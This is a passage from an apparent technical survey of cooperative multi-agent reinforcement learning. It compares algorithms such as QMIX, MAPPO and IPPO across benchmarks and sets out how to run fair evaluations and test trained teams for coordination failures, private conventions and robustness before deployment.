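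With MAPPO, blind agents did as well as sighted ones on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m they did clearly worse but still won often. Blind QMIX agents did well on some maps where blind MAPPO agents had done badly, including 2c_vs_64zg. On 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor and 6h_vs_8z, neither method learned a good blind policy. Ellis and colleagues also hid every feature except the step number from a network that had to predict QMIX's joint values. The network's error was mostly 5–10% of the average value.

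High win rates on the easy maps are weak evidence that agents use their observations. The maps also rarely contain what Ellis and colleagues call meaningful partial observability, where one agent has information that matters to a teammate and that the teammate can't see or infer.

SMACv2 randomises unit types and starting positions in each episode, and gives units their real sight and attack ranges, with a small minimum attack range. Blind agents did not learn a good policy on any of its maps. Sighted agents won about half of the battles between equal armies, but very few when 20 agents faced 23 enemies.

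In a special mode, the first agent to spot an enemy can always see it afterwards, while its teammates never can, even at close range. QMIX and MAPPO did poorly in this mode, although they came close to solving some of the same battles when every agent could see the enemies in its range. Ellis and colleagues had to remove the list of legal attacks that SMAC gives each agent, because an agent could use it to work out which enemies were within reach.

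### The comparisons of 2020 and 2021

In 2020 Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested whether StarCraft teams need centralised values. They trained independent PPO (IPPO) on 16 SMAC maps and found that it matched or beat QMIX on several hard ones. IPPO also had higher win rates than those published for MAPPO, with 80% against 0% on corridor and 60% against 9% on 6h_vs_8z. However, IPPO's settings were chosen separately for each map, while the MAPPO figures came from another group's anonymous draft. In their own runs, replacing the local critics with critics given the full state made results on hard maps substantially worse.

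Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, training nine algorithms on 25 tasks with five runs each. For each environment, they tuned every algorithm on one task, with three runs per setting, and used the best settings on all the others. Methods that can't reuse old data trained for ten times as many steps, for example 40 million in the warehouse against 4 million for QMIX. The researchers argued that this is fair when the simulator is fast.

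No algorithm had the highest return on every task. On the StarCraft map MMM2, VDN and QMIX reached returns of 18.5 and 18.4, slightly ahead of MAPPO's 17.8. In the warehouse task with four robots, MAPPO reached 49.4 and QMIX 0.3. MAA2C, a simpler central-critic method without PPO's clipping, did best in a large foraging task, with 0.95 compared with QMIX's 0.25. COMA and MADDPG were among the weakest on most tasks.

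In the matrix games, sharing information did not stop the algorithms from converging to suboptimal returns. In the penalty game, the team earns 10 per step by agreeing on one of two risky pairs of actions and 2 by playing safe, so the optimum over 25 steps is 250. With penalties of 25 or more for a mismatch, all nine algorithms ended at about 50, the return of the safe equilibrium. In the climbing game, the optimum is 275, but most of the algorithms ended at 175, or 7 per step. Independent Q-learning averaged 195, which is what four runs at 175 and one at 275 would give.

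Yu and colleagues ran equally large hyperparameter searches for MAPPO and the algorithms they compared it with, and in most comparisons used the same number of steps. MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX on nearly all of the 23 SMAC maps. The gap was much larger in football, where MAPPO scored in 88% of attacks with three players against one defender and a goalkeeper, while QMIX scored in 8%. The two methods performed about the same on three particle tasks over ten runs.

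They also traced how much MAPPO depends on ordinary settings. Their advice is to:

- rescale the critic's targets with a running average and standard deviation, which never hurt and was essential on one particle task;
- train on each batch at most 10 times in hard tasks, because 15 passes led to poor policies on hard maps;
- avoid splitting the batch, since using it whole gave the best result on 22 of the 23 maps;
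- keep PPO's clipping limit below 0.2;
- collect large batches, but not so large that they waste steps.

In single-agent control, by contrast, researchers commonly split each batch into 32 or 64 parts and train on it tens of times. Someone who copied those settings could easily have concluded that PPO doesn't work for teams.

### How much of a reported gain comes from the code

Many papers reported beating QMIX by loosening its monotonicity constraint. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) examined the code behind these claims and found that the new methods also differed from QMIX in their optimisers, network sizes and other details. Results conflicted between papers, with QPLEX beating QMIX in its own paper and losing to it in another.

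They started by improving QMIX without touching its mixing rule:

- Replacing the optimiser RMSProp with Adam raised the win rate on corridor by 100 percentage points when many copies of the game ran in parallel.
- Targets that combine several steps of reward sped up learning, but relying too heavily on long reward sums made it unstable.
- A replay buffer of 5,000 episodes was more stable than one of 20,000.
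- Widening the network layers from 64 to 256 units added 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.
- Letting random exploration fade over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 added 38 points on 6h_vs_8z, but a million steps made training collapse.

The last result depends on the set-up. *Beyond Monotonicity*, by a different group whose first author is also named Hu, found that longer exploration didn't help QMIX.

The table collects median win rates, in percent, for the same three algorithms on three hard maps.

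| Algorithm and source | corridor | 6h_vs_8z | 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, figures quoted by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | 0 | 9 | 80 |
| MAPPO, Yu and colleagues | 100 | 88 | 84 |
| IPPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| IPPO, Yu and colleagues | 98 | 84 | 83 |
| QMIX before tuning, Hu and colleagues (2021) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| QMIX, Yu and colleagues | 84 | 9 | 83 |
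| QMIX with one set of tuned settings, Hu and colleagues (2021) | 100 | 84 | 75 |
| QMIX tuned for each map, Hu and colleagues (2021) | 100 | 93 | 93 |

QMIX's win rate on SMAC's corridor map ranges from 0 to 100% depending on who ran the experiment. That range is wider than almost any gap between two good algorithms in a single paper. MAPPO's improvement on the same map is probably due in part to the critic's input, to which Yu and colleagues added details that SMAC's own global state omits, such as which enemies a particular unit can attack.

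Hu and colleagues then tuned the settings of QMIX and competing algorithms in the same way, using two maps to find one set of values for each algorithm. QMIX averaged 94.9% over nine hard SMAC maps and a predator-prey task, compared with 92.7% for Qatten (which mixes utilities with attention), 92.5% for QPLEX, 91.2% for VDN and 90.5% for weighted QMIX. LICA, an actor-critic method with no monotonic restriction, averaged 29.2%.

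This is strong evidence that the rivals' advantage came largely from their code, since the advantage vanished under equal tuning, but it is weaker evidence that QMIX is better than them. Most of QMIX's lead comes from 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one of the two tuning maps, where QMIX won 75% and VDN 43%. Without that map, the five value-based methods lie between 94.3% and 97.1%. The comparison also used smaller versions of some rivals to make the network sizes similar, cutting QPLEX's mixer from 476,000 parameters to 152,000 and LICA's critic from about 30 million to 389,000. Similar sizes make the test fairer in one respect, but the cuts may have removed part of what made those methods work.

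Hu and colleagues went further and argued that the restriction helps. They built an actor-critic method whose critic could have the restriction or not, and the restricted version learned faster on SMAC and a predator-prey task. They argue that SMAC's reward is mostly damage and kills, which divide naturally among the units, so the restriction rules out many useless mixers and few useful ones. They don't extend this argument to tasks that punish an agent for making an attempt alone, and QMIX did badly on such tasks in the predator-prey tests by Tao and colleagues. A ranking of value methods on StarCraft is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on those tasks.

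### Where the ranking stands now

Since 2021, comparisons have moved away from the original SMAC. On SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues ran each method three times for 10 million steps and found QMIX generally slightly ahead of MAPPO, and far ahead on two Protoss maps. QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several maps, especially with 20 units a side. MAPPO was still improving on some of the larger maps when training stopped, so longer training might have changed the ranking.

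Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared 11 algorithms on tasks without opponents, including kitchens, warehouses, foraging and games played from images. Every algorithm had the same number of steps on a given task. QPLEX, MAPPO, MAA2C and CDS (an extension of QPLEX that encourages agents to behave differently) were the most consistent. EOI, EMC and MASER, three exploration methods with strong results on StarCraft or football, did worse than the standard methods on most of the new tasks.

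The best method changes with the task. These are mean returns:

| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAPPO | MAA2C | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 20 × 20 grid, 5 agents | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Hard warehouse, 4 robots, tiny layout | 0.00 | 11.73 | 17.10 | 6.87 | 24.07 |
| Covering 8 landmarks | −6,414 | −13,260 | −5,926 | −5,962 | −6,941 |
| Overcooked, cramped room | 0 | 87 | 280 | 287 | 0 |
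| Overcooked, asymmetric kitchen | 300 | 0 | 0.3 | 488 | 160 |
| Cooperative Pong, from images | 199.6 | 197.8 | 13.2 | −0.3 | 25.6 |

Value methods became less competitive as teams grew, but they were the better choice in Pong. QMIX learned nothing in the warehouse even with 40 million steps, so its failure there in 2021 was not due only to having a tenth of MAPPO's data. QPLEX learned in some runs, which is evidence against the 2021 view that value decomposition needs frequent rewards.

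In this study, Papadopoulos and colleagues did little tuning and mostly used default or published settings, which favours algorithms whose defaults suit the new tasks. Some of their averages may also come from fewer than the five runs they describe. For example, they report 86.67 ± 122.57 for QPLEX in the cramped kitchen, which matches the mean and standard deviation of three runs scoring 260, 0 and 0.

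They also report training times, which most earlier studies left out. In the warehouse, MAPPO took 12 hours on average, QMIX 46 hours and EMC 19 days. In the image games, MAPPO was slower than QMIX, taking 3 days 10 hours against 1 day 16 hours.

### When central information helps

Comparing MAPPO with IPPO is the cleanest test of a centralised critic, because the two can be set up to differ only in the critic's input. The warehouse and foraging results come from Papoudakis and colleagues, and the others from Yu and colleagues.

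| Task | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, tiny, 2 robots (return) | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 4 robots (return) | 31.8 | 49.4 |
| Warehouse, small, 4 robots (return) | 19.8 | 27.0 |
| Hanabi, 2 players (score out of 25) | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| Hanabi, 5 players (score out of 25) | 20.8 | 23.0 |
| Large foraging task, 4 agents (return) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| StarCraft, 5m_vs_6m (win rate) | 87.5% | 89.1% |
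| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m (win rate) | 69.5% | 93.8% |

The central critic helped most when several agents interfered with one another without seeing each other. Four robots that see only the cells around them block each other in narrow aisles, while two rarely meet. In Hanabi, the advantage grew with the number of players, from nothing with two to 0.5 points with three, 1.1 with four and 2.3 with five. Hanabi's critic also received each player's own cards, which that player can't see.

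The two methods performed almost equally on most SMAC maps and were nearly identical on SMACv2. Football can't show a difference between them, because each player's observation already contains the whole state. The similar performance on SMAC and SMACv2 is consistent with the result that accurate joint and local critics give actors the same average gradient.

Q-learners benefit more from pooling, because old replay data mislead independent learners. In the 2021 benchmark, QMIX had a return of 18.4 on the map MMM2, against 13.7 for independent Q-learning, and 31.2 against 22.2 in a particle task where predators chase prey. Exceptions included the map 3s_vs_5z, where independent Q-learning had the highest return of all nine methods.

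Since the IPPO agents in these tests share network weights, comparing them with MAPPO shows only the value of a central critic, not of centralised training as a whole. When Papoudakis and colleagues removed weight sharing, average returns fell in every environment except the matrix games. The average differences were within the noise, but some individual differences were large, mainly in tasks with rare rewards.

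Two recent studies found cases where centralised learning did not help. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, used tables instead of networks so that function approximation couldn't affect the result. Two predators chased two prey on a small grid, and agents either learned separately or shared a table of joint action values. The shared table made the agents worse in both roles and did not improve the predators' coordination. However, one predator can catch prey alone in this task. The agents also chose their actions by averaging the joint table over the partner's possible actions, which discards much of its information. When both predators played the best joint action, which requires them to choose together, they caught faster prey 42% sooner on the smaller grid. They gained nothing on the larger grid, where in most cases they had never tried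 that action.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) compares 16 training algorithms on tasks where agents have partly conflicting interests. Centralised training did better than independent learning in tasks that depend on coordination or on preventing free-riding. Independent learners matched or beat it in tasks where agents gain from returning each other's favours over time. These agents don't share one reward, so the result applies only loosely to teams that do.

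*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* reports that, in teams with members the designer doesn't control, critics given all agents' histories matched or beat critics given less information across a range of tasks. The paper also gives conditions under which the additional input strictly reduces variance, so the higher variance that Lyu and colleagues found with joint critics doesn't affect every method.

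### Running a fair comparison

Each algorithm, including the baseline, needs the same tuning budget, counted in runs or computing hours, on the same tuning tasks. The hyperparameter values that Hu and colleagues list for value methods allow 576 combinations. Their computer took up to nine hours for a run of 10 million steps, so trying every combination once on one map could take 216 days. A realistic budget might be 20 settings per algorithm, drawn at random from ranges fixed beforehand. The final runs should use new seeds, because the winning setting won partly by luck, and should include tasks not used for tuning.

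Small differences in code need the same care. In the study by Atif and Atif, the rule for breaking ties between equally valued actions decided which method won on the larger grid. Untried actions all kept their starting value of zero, so ties were common. The agents had already passed a check against random opponents, and the problem appeared only when all methods used the same tie rule. The check against random opponents is still worth running, because comparing two teams that have barely learned is meaningless.

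The number of environment steps matters most when the simulator is slow, and computing time matters most when it is fast, so results should include both, preferably as curves. The 2021 decision to give on-policy methods ten times more steps suits fast simulators, while Yu and colleagues' choice to give all methods the same number suits slow ones.

Evaluation should run with exploration turned off and over enough episodes to estimate performance precisely. If a team's true win rate is 85%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points over 32 test battles and about 1 point over 1,000. Reporting the best score seen during training makes every method look better than it is, and helps erratic methods most. Reporting the score at a fixed final checkpoint avoids this.

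Averaging results over tasks requires a common scale. Papoudakis and colleagues set the worst algorithm on each task to 0 and the best to 1. If two algorithms have returns of 80 and 90, they score 0 and 1. Adding a third with a return of 0 raises the first one's score to 0.89, though its performance is the same. With fixed reference points, such as a random team and a strong hand-written one, an algorithm's score doesn't depend on which others are included.

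It also helps to record how the team earned its return. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, found that teams with nearly identical returns can coordinate very differently. Their task-allocation test counts clashes, where agents pick the same task, and the turns wasted as a result. Penalising clashes in the reward changed the agents' coordination but hardly changed the return. Similar counts work in other environments, such as blocked moves in a warehouse or failed joint pick-ups in foraging. Ellis and colleagues recommend using more than one benchmark, since a flaw like SMAC's predictability affects all the maps in a family.

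### Five runs and two averages

Suppose five runs of one algorithm that differ only in random seed win 90, 88, 85, 80 and 20 percent of their test battles. The mean is 72.6 percent and the median is 85 percent.

No run scored near the mean of 72.6%, because four runs did well and one failed. The median does not reveal the failure. It would still be 85% if the last two runs had both scored 0%, while the mean would drop to 52.6%. The interquartile mean, a popular compromise that discards the top and bottom quarter of runs, is about 84% here and does not reveal the failure either.

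Choosing the mean or the median can also reverse a ranking. If a second algorithm wins 75, 74, 73, 72 and 71 percent, its mean and median are both 73. It is then slightly better than the first algorithm by the mean but 12 percentage points worse by the median.

Many StarCraft papers report medians, which can hide poor runs. On the 6h_vs_8z map, Yu and colleagues report a median win rate of 84.4% for IPPO over six runs. The standard deviation is 33.3, so at least one run did much worse than the median.

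Confidence intervals show that five runs give only an imprecise estimate of the win rate. The textbook formula gives an interval of 36 to 109% for the mean, which includes impossible win rates because the formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution. A bootstrap interval avoids that assumption by drawing five runs at random from the original five, allowing repeats, computing their mean or median, and doing this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results run from about 46 to 88% for the mean and from 20 to 90%, the whole range of the data, for the median.

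Five runs are also too few for some common tests. The exact Wilcoxon test compares two methods seed by seed, and with five paired seeds its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. Even a method that does better on every seed therefore can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Atif and Atif used this test with ten paired seeds, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.002.

Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. If one run in five fails on average, three runs have a 49% chance of including a failure, five have a 67% chance and ten have an 89% chance. One failure in five runs is consistent with a true failure rate from about 1% to 72%.

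Plotting every run requires no extra training and shows variation that averages hide. Which summary statistic matters depends on how the designer will use the algorithm. Someone who can train only one team should care about the mean and the chance of failure. Someone who can train five teams and keep the best should compare the best of five from each algorithm, choosing the best team on one set of episodes and measuring its performance on another.

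## Checking a trained team before it is used

Benchmarks rank algorithms by their results over many runs, but a designer deploys one particular set of trained networks, and no proof guarantees how it will behave. That team therefore needs its own tests, with the agents running without their critic, mixer or any other central input.

### The loss from acting alone

A central controller's best return is an upper limit for any team whose members act alone. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, computed this limit for small maintenance problems. They measure the team's shortfall as

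price of decentralisation = (C_team − C*) / C* × 100%

where C_team is the team's expected cost and C* is the controller's lowest possible cost.

Their system has four components, each undamaged, badly damaged or failed. Each component has its own agent, which at each step does nothing, inspects the component or repairs it. An inspection gives a noisy reading that only that agent sees. The system works if at least k of the four components work, so k = 4 leaves no spares and k = 1 leaves three. There are only 81 joint states and 81 joint actions, so a planning program called SARSOP can find a near-optimal controller.

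Bhustali and colleagues trained nine algorithms ten times each and estimated costs from 100,000 simulated episodes. The table shows how much more each algorithm's best run cost than SARSOP's controller.

| Method | k = 4 (no spares) | k = 3 | k = 2 | k = 1 (three spares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Q-learner | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| MAPPO | 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| IPPO | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
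| QMIX | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| VDN | −0.1% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| Best hand-written rule | 22.1% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 39.2% |

The average price across seven methods with separate agents rose from 0.3% with no spares to 10.3% with three. One of the seven, DCMAC, lets every agent read the whole team's information while acting, so it isn't decentralised in the usual sense. Without DCMAC, the average with three spares is 10.9%.

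DCMAC lost 6.8% with three spares, even though its agents had full information. A controller always has an optimal deterministic policy, and agents that all see the same information can each carry out their own part of it. DCMAC's loss must therefore come from training or from its small networks, and some of the other methods' loss probably does too.

Spare components create a coordination problem. Suppose two components have both failed and one working component is enough to avoid an outage, which costs 100. Agent 1 can repair one component for 10, and agent 2 can repair the other for 12. The best plan is for only agent 1 to repair. If agent 2 acts at random, the team's average cost is (100 + 12)/2 = 56 when agent 1 does nothing and (10 + 22)/2 = 16 when it repairs. Agent 2 faces almost the same choice if agent 1 acts at random, so both repair and the team pays 22. VDN fitted to uniform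 data makes the same mistake. QMIX can represent the best joint action here, although Bhustali and colleagues argue that it can't. However, it ranks the single repair highest only if it badly misestimates the other outcomes, so a fit that weights all outcomes equally avoids that ranking.

The measured extra costs are probably too low, for two reasons. First, they come from the best of ten runs. With three spares, MAPPO's median run cost 12.6% more than the controller computed by the planner, SARSOP, and its worst run cost 30% more. Second, SARSOP ran out of time after 48 hours, before it had determined the optimal cost. With three spares, its controller cost 50.41, while its approximate lower bound on the optimal cost was 43.67. If the optimal cost were 43.67, MAPPO's best run would cost 24% more than the optimum, compared with the measured 7.4% over SARSOP's controller.

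A large gap between a team's score and a central controller's doesn't always mean that training failed. In the game where agent 1 must name a colour that only agent 2 has seen, separate agents fall short of a controller however well they train. A designer can check whether missing information is the cause by training a version whose agents see everyone's observations while acting. If that version does much better, the original agents lack information. If it does no better, the problem is more likely to be how they learn to coordinate.

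If a team is too large for a planner, the comparison can use a version of the task with two or three agents, along with a trained central controller on the full task if one is feasible. Hand-written rules are worth including but are a weak benchmark, since every method in the table beat the best rule, including those with a shortfall above 10%.

### Starting situations in which the team fails

An average return can hide rare, serious failures. If 1,000 randomly chosen test episodes contain no collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding rarer failures takes many more episodes or a search that favours situations where failure seems likely.

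Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a filter called DisQ for such a search. Agents that share a reward should expect similar returns from the same situation, so DisQ looks for starting states where their expectations differ:

1. Generate a starting state, for example by placing the agents at random.
2. Ask each agent's network for the value of its best action there.
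3. Add up the differences between these values over all pairs of agents.
4. Run the episode only if the total exceeds a threshold, set at the 90th percentile of the totals in 25 trial episodes.

DisQ can skip a state after one pass through each network, without running a simulation. In one state it selected, two agents that had to cover two landmarks had a disagreement of 4.5, above the threshold of 3.79. The predicted return was about −40, but the actual return was −83.

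Gross and colleagues applied the filter to random testing and to a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the starting positions that gave the lowest rewards. They used four environments: landmark covering with two to six agents, a speaker guiding a listener, coin collecting, and a knight and a wizard fighting zombies. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was no higher than those of the worst 5% of random episodes for the same team, so about 5% of episodes in random testing are failures by definition. Each method had 25 budgets of 1,000 episodes, and states that DisQ skipped counted towards the budget. The table gives the number of failures found and, in brackets, their share of the episodes actually run.

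| Team | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, separate networks | 1,250 (5.0%) | 491 (11.4%) | 2,691 (10.8%) | 1,008 (22.7%) |
| Two agents covering landmarks, separate networks | 1,250 (5.0%) | 279 (8.5%) | 3,751 (15.0%) | 812 (20.3%) |
| Three agents covering landmarks, shared network | 1,250 (5.0%) | 138 (3.4%) | 5,166 (20.7%) | 215 (5.9%) |
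| Four agents covering landmarks, shared network | 1,250 (5.0%) | 241 (7.0%) | 6,795 (27.2%) | 1,318 (26.4%) |
| Knight and wizard, separate networks | 1,481 (5.9%) | 216 (5.9%) | 1,589 (6.4%) | 433 (5.5%) |

The plain genetic search found the most failures in every row. DisQ's advantage is that it needs few episodes. With the speaker and listener, it found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing needed 25,000 to find 1,250. Needing fewer episodes matters when each one takes hours or uses real robots, but much less when a simulator runs thousands of episodes a minute.

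The filter examines only the first moment of an episode, so it misses disagreements that arise later. For two landmark-covering agents with separate networks, 59.5% of failures showed a disagreement only later, and another 18.2% never showed one. With the knight and wizard, the starting positions explained just 0.4% of the variation in reward, so choosing among them had little effect. The filter is also unreliable for half-trained networks because their value estimates are still poor.

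Not every failure in the table involves coordination, since a low reward can come from one agent acting badly alone. Coordination trouble is still more common in failures. For the two landmark-covering agents with separate networks, collisions occurred in 47.6% of failures and 21.7% of other episodes.

DisQ suits agents trained by ordinary Q-learning, with separate or shared networks, and Gross and colleagues tested it only on such agents. The utilities in VDN and QMIX need not be expected returns, so a difference between them may be meaningless. MAPPO's agents usually share one critic. Even when agents estimate their expected returns correctly, the estimates can differ because one agent knows more than another.

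Teams trained in other ways can still be tested with a genetic search, or with the approach that Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, applied to TiZero, a strong pre-trained football team. His method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 cells and stores, for each cell, the most damaging situation found so far with the ball there. It repeatedly alters a stored situation and keeps the new version if TiZero falls further short of a reference team in it. The comparison with a reference team is needed because some situations are hopeless for any team and so don't reveal weaknesses particular to TiZero. Storing one situation per cell prevents the search from returning many copies of the same weakness.

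A targeted search can't be used to estimate how often the team will fail in use, because it picks states where failures are likely. That estimate requires testing the team from starting states drawn as often as they will occur in practice.

### Partners from separate training runs

Agents that train together can agree on signals that other agents don't understand. Suppose agent 2 in the colour game can send agent 1 a single bit. One training run may settle on 0 for red and 1 for blue, and another on the reverse. Each pair earns 1 point. If agent 1 from one run is paired with agent 2 from the other, agent 1 always names the wrong colour and the pair earns 0, which is worse than guessing.

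Centralised training encourages private conventions because it rewards a team only for how well its own members do together. When two codes work equally well for the team, chance decides between them, and shared weights or gradients passed between agents make it easy for the whole team to adopt the same one. Independent learners that train side by side can also form conventions. Cross-play tests for these conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs.

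Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to show that joint training can rule out the safest choice. Two players each pull a lever and score its value if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine, but two players from separate runs match on average once in nine attempts, for an average score of 0.11. If every player chose the tenth lever, every pair would score 0.9.

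In the card game Hanabi, twelve agents that Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained with a strong method scored 23.97 out of 25 with their own partners but 2.52 with one another. In one mixed pair, the first agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second".

Other-play gives each agent its own random relabelling of the card colours in every training episode. Codes that depend on a particular colour then stop working, while hints that carry their literal meaning still work. This raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed the score with the training partner. Also training the agents to predict which cards are playable raised the cross-play score to 22.07. But the designer has to know which labels are interchangeable, which is easy for card colours and harder for most real tasks.

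Agreement among runs of one method doesn't guarantee agreement with anyone else. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, measured both in two-player Hanabi:

| Method | Own partner | Another run of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot that follows written conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with a larger entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
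| Program written by GPT-6 Astra | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| IPPO guided by that program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

An entropy bonus rewards agents for keeping their choices random during training. The larger bonus almost closed the gap between runs but did not help with the bots in the last two columns. Astra's program did better with both kinds of bot. Chirra and colleagues had given the language model a description of conventions that human players use, which helped mostly with the bot in the last column. Without the description, Astra's programs scored 12.09 with that bot and 17.02 with the bots trained on human games, still ahead of both IPPO versions. The model wrote and tested the program in at most two hours. The last row is a network trained by IPPO with an extra loss that pulls its actions towards the program's. This is practical for a team that must work with people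 who already have conventions, if someone can write the conventions down.

Language models can also help agents coordinate when nobody supplies a convention. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, agents trained together scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with partners from other training runs. Astra's programs scored 161 with their own partners and 155 with partners from other runs. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that the programs may agree partly because the language model that wrote them had the same background knowledge each time.

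Five training runs of a two-agent team give 20 mixed pairs, with agents from different runs, to compare with the five original pairs. Listing the score of every pair helps because one bad run can drag down the average. In larger teams, swapping in one agent at a time shows which roles depend on a convention. A low score for mixed teams matters if people or other companies' machines will join the team, or if the designer plans to retrain one agent without the others, but it is harmless if the same networks will always work together.

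### Conditions that differ from the simulator

Every simulator leaves something out. Some energy management simulators, such as CityLearn, ignore losses and congestion on the power grid (Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera, 2026, *MARLEM*). Batteries that all discharge when the price peaks can do well in such a simulator but overload a real line.

A policy's good score can depend on the simulator's wear probabilities being accurate, as with the best policy that Bhustali and colleagues' central-critic method learned with three spares. Agents 1 and 2 each repair their component every five steps, at staggered times, and never inspect it. Agents 3 and 4 do nothing. Component 1 has a 17% chance of failing within five steps of a successful repair. If both of its wear probabilities were twice those in the simulator, the chance would be 48%, and the agents would keep the same schedule because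 their observations would not change.

The same policy cannot compensate for an agent that stops working. If agent 1 broke down, agents 3 and 4 would still do nothing, because each sees only its own component. A central controller could reassign agent 1's work.

Useful changes to test include sensor noise, wear or friction, delayed actions, unfamiliar starting positions and the loss of one agent, as well as message faults if the team communicates. The designer changes one quantity in small steps and records where the return falls below an acceptable level, then tries pairs of changes, since two faults that are harmless alone can be serious together. The designer should also test a reference controller or hand-written rule under the same changes. If the team's return falls from 90 to 70 and the rule's from 80 to 60, the task has become harder for both, but if the rule's return stays at 80,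 the team has a weakness that the rule does not share.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The team falls far short of a central controller, and so do agents that see everything | Training settled on a poor joint action | Slower-fading or joint exploration, or a richer value function |
| The team falls far short, but agents that see everything don't | Agents lack information that a teammate has | Messages or better sensors |
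| The average is good but some starts go badly | Training rarely visited those starts | More training from them and similar ones |
| Agents do well with their own partners and badly in cross-play | A private convention | Keep one run's agents together, or train with other-play or a larger entropy bonus |
| Cross-play is good but people do badly with the agents | The agents' convention differs from people's | Training towards a written convention |
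| The return collapses when one simulator setting changes | The policy depends on that setting's exact value | Vary it during training, and let agents measure it |
| Nobody takes over when an agent stops | Teammates can't tell, or never met the case | A status signal, and training episodes in which agents drop out |

Retraining a team on the failures found in a test makes that test easier to pass without making the team safer elsewhere. The designer should therefore set aside some starting states, partners and simulator settings at the outset and use them only for the final check.
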